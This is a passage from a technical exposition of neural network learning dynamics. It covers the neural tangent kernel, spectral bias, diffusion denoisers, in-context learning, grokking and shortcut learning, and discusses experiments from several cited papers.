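A neural network's outputs depend nonlinearly on its weights, so the matrix-exponential solution generally does not describe its training. The solution still holds almost unchanged if the weights stay close to their starting values, as they do in some very wide networks. When a network forms new features, the directions and their rates change during training, so the linear theory no longer predicts the order of learning.

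### The tangent kernel

Let f be the vector of a network's outputs on the n training examples, and θ the vector of its P weights. A matrix J takes the place of the data matrix X. Its entry in row i and column j is the slope ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ, the change in the output for example i per unit change in weight j. In a linear model these slopes are the features themselves, so J = X. Gradient flow on the squared error changes the weights at the rate

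dθ/dt = Jᵀ(y − f)/n

By the chain rule, the outputs change at the rate J(dθ/dt). The errors r = y − f therefore obey

dr/dt = −Kr/n, where K = JJᵀ

K is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two outputs' slopes with respect to that weight. The entry is large if the weight changes that raise the output for one example also raise it for the other.

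This equation is exact for any network with well-defined slopes, but J depends on the weights, so K normally changes during training. If K stays constant, the solution is

r(t) = e^(−Kt/n) r(0)

This is the formula for the training errors of a linear model, with K in place of XXᵀ. Each eigenvector of K/n is a pattern of errors across the examples, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which that pattern shrinks. The output for a new input x follows from the vector k(x) of kernel entries between x and the training examples. If K is invertible,

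f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt/n)) r(0)

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K approaches a fixed limit as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays there for any finite training time. A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the units' activities divided by √m, and all weights start with a typical size of 1. Each slope is then about 1/√m. If the weights move together, each needs to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by 1, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. Such small movements hardly affect the slopes. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the same condition for using the linear solution, which is that the network must be wide enough for its parameters to stay near their starting point.

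Jacot and colleagues also checked networks of finite width. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer had visibly grown, while that of a network with 10,000 units had hardly changed. For 512 handwritten digits, the three largest rates were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, giving time constants of about 22, 930 and 1,280 steps. They then trained networks on a target that differed from the initial output only along the direction with the second-largest rate. The wider the network, the more closely it followed the predicted exponential. Narrower networks also moved in other directions and converged faster, perhaps because their kernels grew. The experiment confirms the predicted rate for wide networks, but it doesn't test the order of learning because there was only one direction to learn.

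### When the kernel changes

The slope with respect to a weight between a hidden unit and the output is that unit's activity. If the unit starts to respond to a new pattern in the inputs, J changes, and K changes with it. A network with a constant kernel is therefore a linear model whose features come from its random starting weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the objection to the theory that, with a constant kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its outputs evolve.

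When K changes, its eigenvectors can rotate, so a pattern of errors that shrank independently at first may later mix with others. The rates can also change, as in a two-layer linear network, where the kernel for a direction of strength 1 that starts from 0.001 grows a thousandfold during training. But a changing kernel does not always mean new features, since it may only grow in overall scale, which speeds up all directions equally.

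### Low frequencies first

Neural networks usually fit the slowly varying part of a function before its rapid oscillations. Rahaman and colleagues called this spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues called it the frequency principle. For very wide networks, we can derive this tendency from the kernel.

Consider inputs spread evenly around a circle and a network with one very wide hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The network has no bias terms, the constants that are normally added to each unit's input. Up to a constant factor, the kernel for two inputs separated by an angle φ is

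(sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ)/π

The eigenvectors are waves around the circle. A wave with two cycles has a rate of 0.158, and the rate falls to 0.017 for four cycles, 0.0034 for eight and 0.0008 for sixteen. At high frequencies, doubling the frequency makes learning take about four times as long.

However, the network never learns a wave with three cycles, which has a rate of zero, even though it learns the wave with four. Without bias terms, this network can represent only the sum of a linear function and a function that has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it cannot represent a three-cycle wave. The network learns low frequencies first only when the kernel gives them higher rates.

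Luo and colleagues have proved a version of the frequency principle for deep networks in general, under smoothness assumptions, but their result is too coarse to distinguish between architectures. Engineers can weaken the bias toward low frequencies by supplying sines and cosines of the inputs as features, so that a network can learn rapid oscillations sooner. Neural radiance fields, which reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, use this method.

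"Frequency" here means how rapidly a network's output changes with its input. Images also have spatial frequencies, low for broad shapes and high for fine textures. Natural images vary much more in broad shapes than in fine textures, so the linear theory also predicts that a model of images learns the broad shapes first.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To train one, engineers add noise of known strength σ to real images and have the model predict the originals. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solve this training problem exactly for a linear denoiser. The noise adds σ² to the input variance in every direction, so the weights along a direction with variance s converge at a rate proportional to s + σ².

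To generate images, the model applies its denoisers from high noise levels down to almost zero. The variance of the generated images along a direction depends mostly on noise levels comparable to or below the variation along that direction. At those levels, the denoisers learn at a rate roughly proportional to s, so the time to learn the variance is roughly proportional to 1/s. Wang and Pehlevan measure this time by when the generated variance reaches the geometric mean of its initial and final values.

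They then tested whether the time still follows a power law, s^(−α), in nonlinear networks. They trained fully connected networks on artificial Gaussian data and on 32-by-32-pixel photographs of faces. They also trained a convolutional U-Net on the faces. The U-Net is the standard network for image diffusion and applies small filters across the image at several resolutions. For the fully connected network on faces, they fitted one exponent to directions whose variance had to rise during training and another to those whose variance had to fall. They left out directions that started within a factor of two of their final variance.

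| Model and data | Exponent α | Learning time with 1/100 of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear denoiser, theory | about 1 | about 100 times as long |
| Fully connected, 256-dimensional Gaussian data | 1.08 | 145 times as long |
| Fully connected, faces, rising variance | 0.48 | 9 times as long |
| Fully connected, faces, falling variance | 0.35 | 5 times as long |
| Convolutional U-Net, faces | about 0 | about the same |

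For Gaussian data, the linear theory is accurate even though the network is deep and nonlinear. For faces, the network still learns features in the predicted order, and the power laws fit well. But Wang and Pehlevan understate the difference when they call the bias "slightly attenuated", because an exponent of 0.48 reduces a predicted hundredfold delay to a ninefold one. They found similar results for three other image datasets.

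The U-Net did not learn in the predicted order. The first images it generated contained small coherent patches instead of the blurred outlines of faces. Variance rose at almost the same time along all the directions where it had to increase, and fell later along those where it had to decrease.

Convolution alone cannot explain this. Wang and Pehlevan show that a linear convolutional network with filters as wide as the image learns faster but still follows the inverse-variance law. They suspect that small filters are responsible, because each one affects many frequencies at once, but they have no full theory of the U-Net. In a linear model with small filters, the weights converge in order of patch variance, which does not translate into an order for whole images.

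They suggest that slow learning of low-variance directions may explain why generated images often have wrong details, such as badly formed finger joints. Their U-Net result weakens this explanation for the models most often used to generate images.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can infer a task from examples in their prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) studies how a transformer with one attention layer, without the usual nonlinear function, acquires this ability. Each prompt contains several pairs (x, y) with y = Wx, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict the corresponding y. The matrix W differs between tasks.

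The input x has variance s along a given direction. If all the matrices share the same directions, two weights p and q determine what the model learns along each one. Their product follows the S-shaped logistic curve of a two-layer linear network, with a learning time roughly proportional to 1/s². The variance is squared because the prediction multiplies the new input by averages over the examples in the prompt. With 20 examples per prompt, two directions with variances 1 and 0.1, and products that start at 0.001, the second direction takes about 130 times as long to learn as the first. The loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

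Mainali and Teixeira then looked for stages in transformers with nonlinear attention and one to four layers. They tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices (roughly, the number of directions in use) and recalculated it after removing the directions that seemed to converge first. In models with at least two layers, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, especially in the matrices that determine which parts of the prompt attend to which. The one-layer model, which failed at the task, showed no dips.

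These dips suggest that transformers learn in stages, but Mainali and Teixeira did not measure the input variance along the directions involved. Their results therefore do not test the 1/s² law or show which features of language the models learn first. Naidu and colleagues (2026) identified features more directly in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. According to a summary of their work in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), features that the models needed for their answers developed during long plateaus, before the loss improved. Transformers, like linear models, can therefore learn while the loss is flat.

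### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in accuracy on new examples. A standard task for studying it is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers and must give the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed number such as 97. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first behaves like a linear model with a constant kernel and only later forms the features the task requires. They could produce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, digit recognition and modular addition by changing how strongly they confined training to this linear regime.

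Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, describes the transition for a network with one hidden layer. At first, the output layer does most of the learning, fitting the training data with the hidden layer's random features. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer begins as noise, then carries information about the labels, and finally shrinks to a size proportional to the weight decay. This remaining gradient slowly builds new features. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 40% of all pairs modulo 71, averaging over 15 runs. They grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Tian explains that grokking can still occur without weight decay if the output layer takes longer to fit the data, because the hidden layer then receives a useful gradient for longer.

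The inverse-variance law cannot rank the features in this task. All numbers are equally common, so the inputs have equal variance in every relevant direction, and no linear function of them helps to predict the answer. Tian's network forms features that are waves over the numbers. Each hidden unit maximises a function that has the same value for every frequency when the modulus is odd, so the random starting weights determine which frequency the unit learns.

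Pracher and colleagues explain what drives the change after the network has fitted its data. They consider networks whose output is multiplied by 2ᴰ when all weights double. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, D = 2. If the kernel is constant and training uses weight decay β, a fraction

Dβ/(k + Dβ)

of the target remains unlearned along a direction with kernel eigenvalue k. With β = 0.01 and D = 2, this is 2% for an eigenvalue of 1 and 50% for an eigenvalue of 0.02. The network may already classify every training example correctly, but the remaining errors continue to change the kernel. If they strengthen the directions that the task requires, the network eventually generalises. The theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

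To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Periodic patterns in its kernel grew stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. They also trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay, and 1,890 small transformers. In both groups, the delay followed the predicted law.

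Linear models with weight decay can follow the same delay law, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, so the delay alone is not evidence of feature learning. The change in the kernel distinguishes their networks from these linear models. Their theory assumes, without deriving it from the architecture, that the remaining errors strengthen the useful directions.

Other measurements are hard to reconcile with a long linear stage, in which the kernel stays constant until the network generalises. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the kernel changed substantially before performance on new examples improved. *Two Speeds of Learning* reports that the hidden representation and the output layer were improving during this period. The alignment between the kernel and the labels rose steadily in some runs but not in others. These results fit better with the account of Pracher and colleagues, in which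 the kernel is nearly constant only while the network first fits the data.

### Easy features and predictive features

In the rain and umbrellas example, a linear model temporarily relied on umbrellas because they shared a fast direction with rain. A neural network may rely on such a feature permanently. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails under other conditions. For example, a background of water can help a classifier recognise seabirds, but it doesn't help when a seabird is on land. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. The paper's measure compares how much a model uses two features, so by that measure a feature is a shortcut only relative to another.

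In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two reasons a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features embedded in 100-dimensional inputs. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was no more predictive but had a larger scale. They then compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier, which uses both features to the right extent.

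Networks with nonlinear hidden units relied too much on the shortcut, sometimes even when it was less predictive than the core feature. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and had 64 times the scale, this bias increased with depth. Networks with linear hidden units were relatively unbiased.

The last result is consistent with the exact solution, in which a feature with a larger scale is learned faster. The scales affect how fast a linear regression learns each feature, but not the predictions it makes once training is complete. If the two features were uncorrelated and otherwise equal, a scale ratio of 64 would make their rates differ by a factor of 4,096. With a step size that learns the shortcut's weight in exactly one step, the regression would need about 19,000 steps to learn 99% of the core feature's weight. Stopping earlier would leave it biased towards the shortcut.

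Hermann and colleagues also analysed the kernels of very wide two-layer networks. They proved that the linear kernel is not biased towards available features, but an approximate ReLU kernel is. When two features are equally predictive, the ReLU network is always more sensitive to the one with the larger scale. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, the bias favours the shortcut once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The proof establishes the direction of the bias but does not show that it is large. The difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, and the calculation assumes that the examples in each class lie close together.

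Their experiments with images provide more practical evidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. On photographs of birds, it used the background more than an optimal classifier would. It might have done so for some reason other than the background's availability, but it recognised the birds better when Hermann and colleagues enlarged them, removed parts of the background or took away its colour, as one would expect if availability matters.

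### How one feature can slow another

Under squared error, directions do not interact as long as the kernel is constant. Most classifiers instead use cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the model gives the correct label a higher probability. With two classes, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m measures how strongly the model favours the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. If a fast feature has already raised m to 5 on most examples, a slower feature receives about a seventieth of the gradient from those examples that it would have received at m = 0.

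*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed it in networks with a constant kernel. They proved that, with two slightly overlapping features and a penalty on large weights, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Training to the end does not remove the imbalance in this setting.

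They proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps m from growing so large that the gradient disappears. They tested it on artificially coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images.

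A normally trained network had 23.7% test accuracy. Spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. On images with only the colour, the network with spectral decoupling did as badly as the normally trained one, so it had learned the colour too. But it was less confident in the colour, and the shape could outweigh it.

In the training data, the colour predicted the label better than the shape, which agreed with only 75% of the labels, so this experiment does not show a preference for an easy feature over a more predictive one. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test conditions to tune every method they compared, which would be impossible if the shortcut were unknown.

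In another test, they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The normally trained network was right on 94.6% of images overall but only 40.4% of those in its worst group, blond men. A version of spectral decoupling with four separately tuned settings raised the worst-group accuracy to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. The training images therefore contained enough information to recognise blond men much better, but ordinary training made little use of it.
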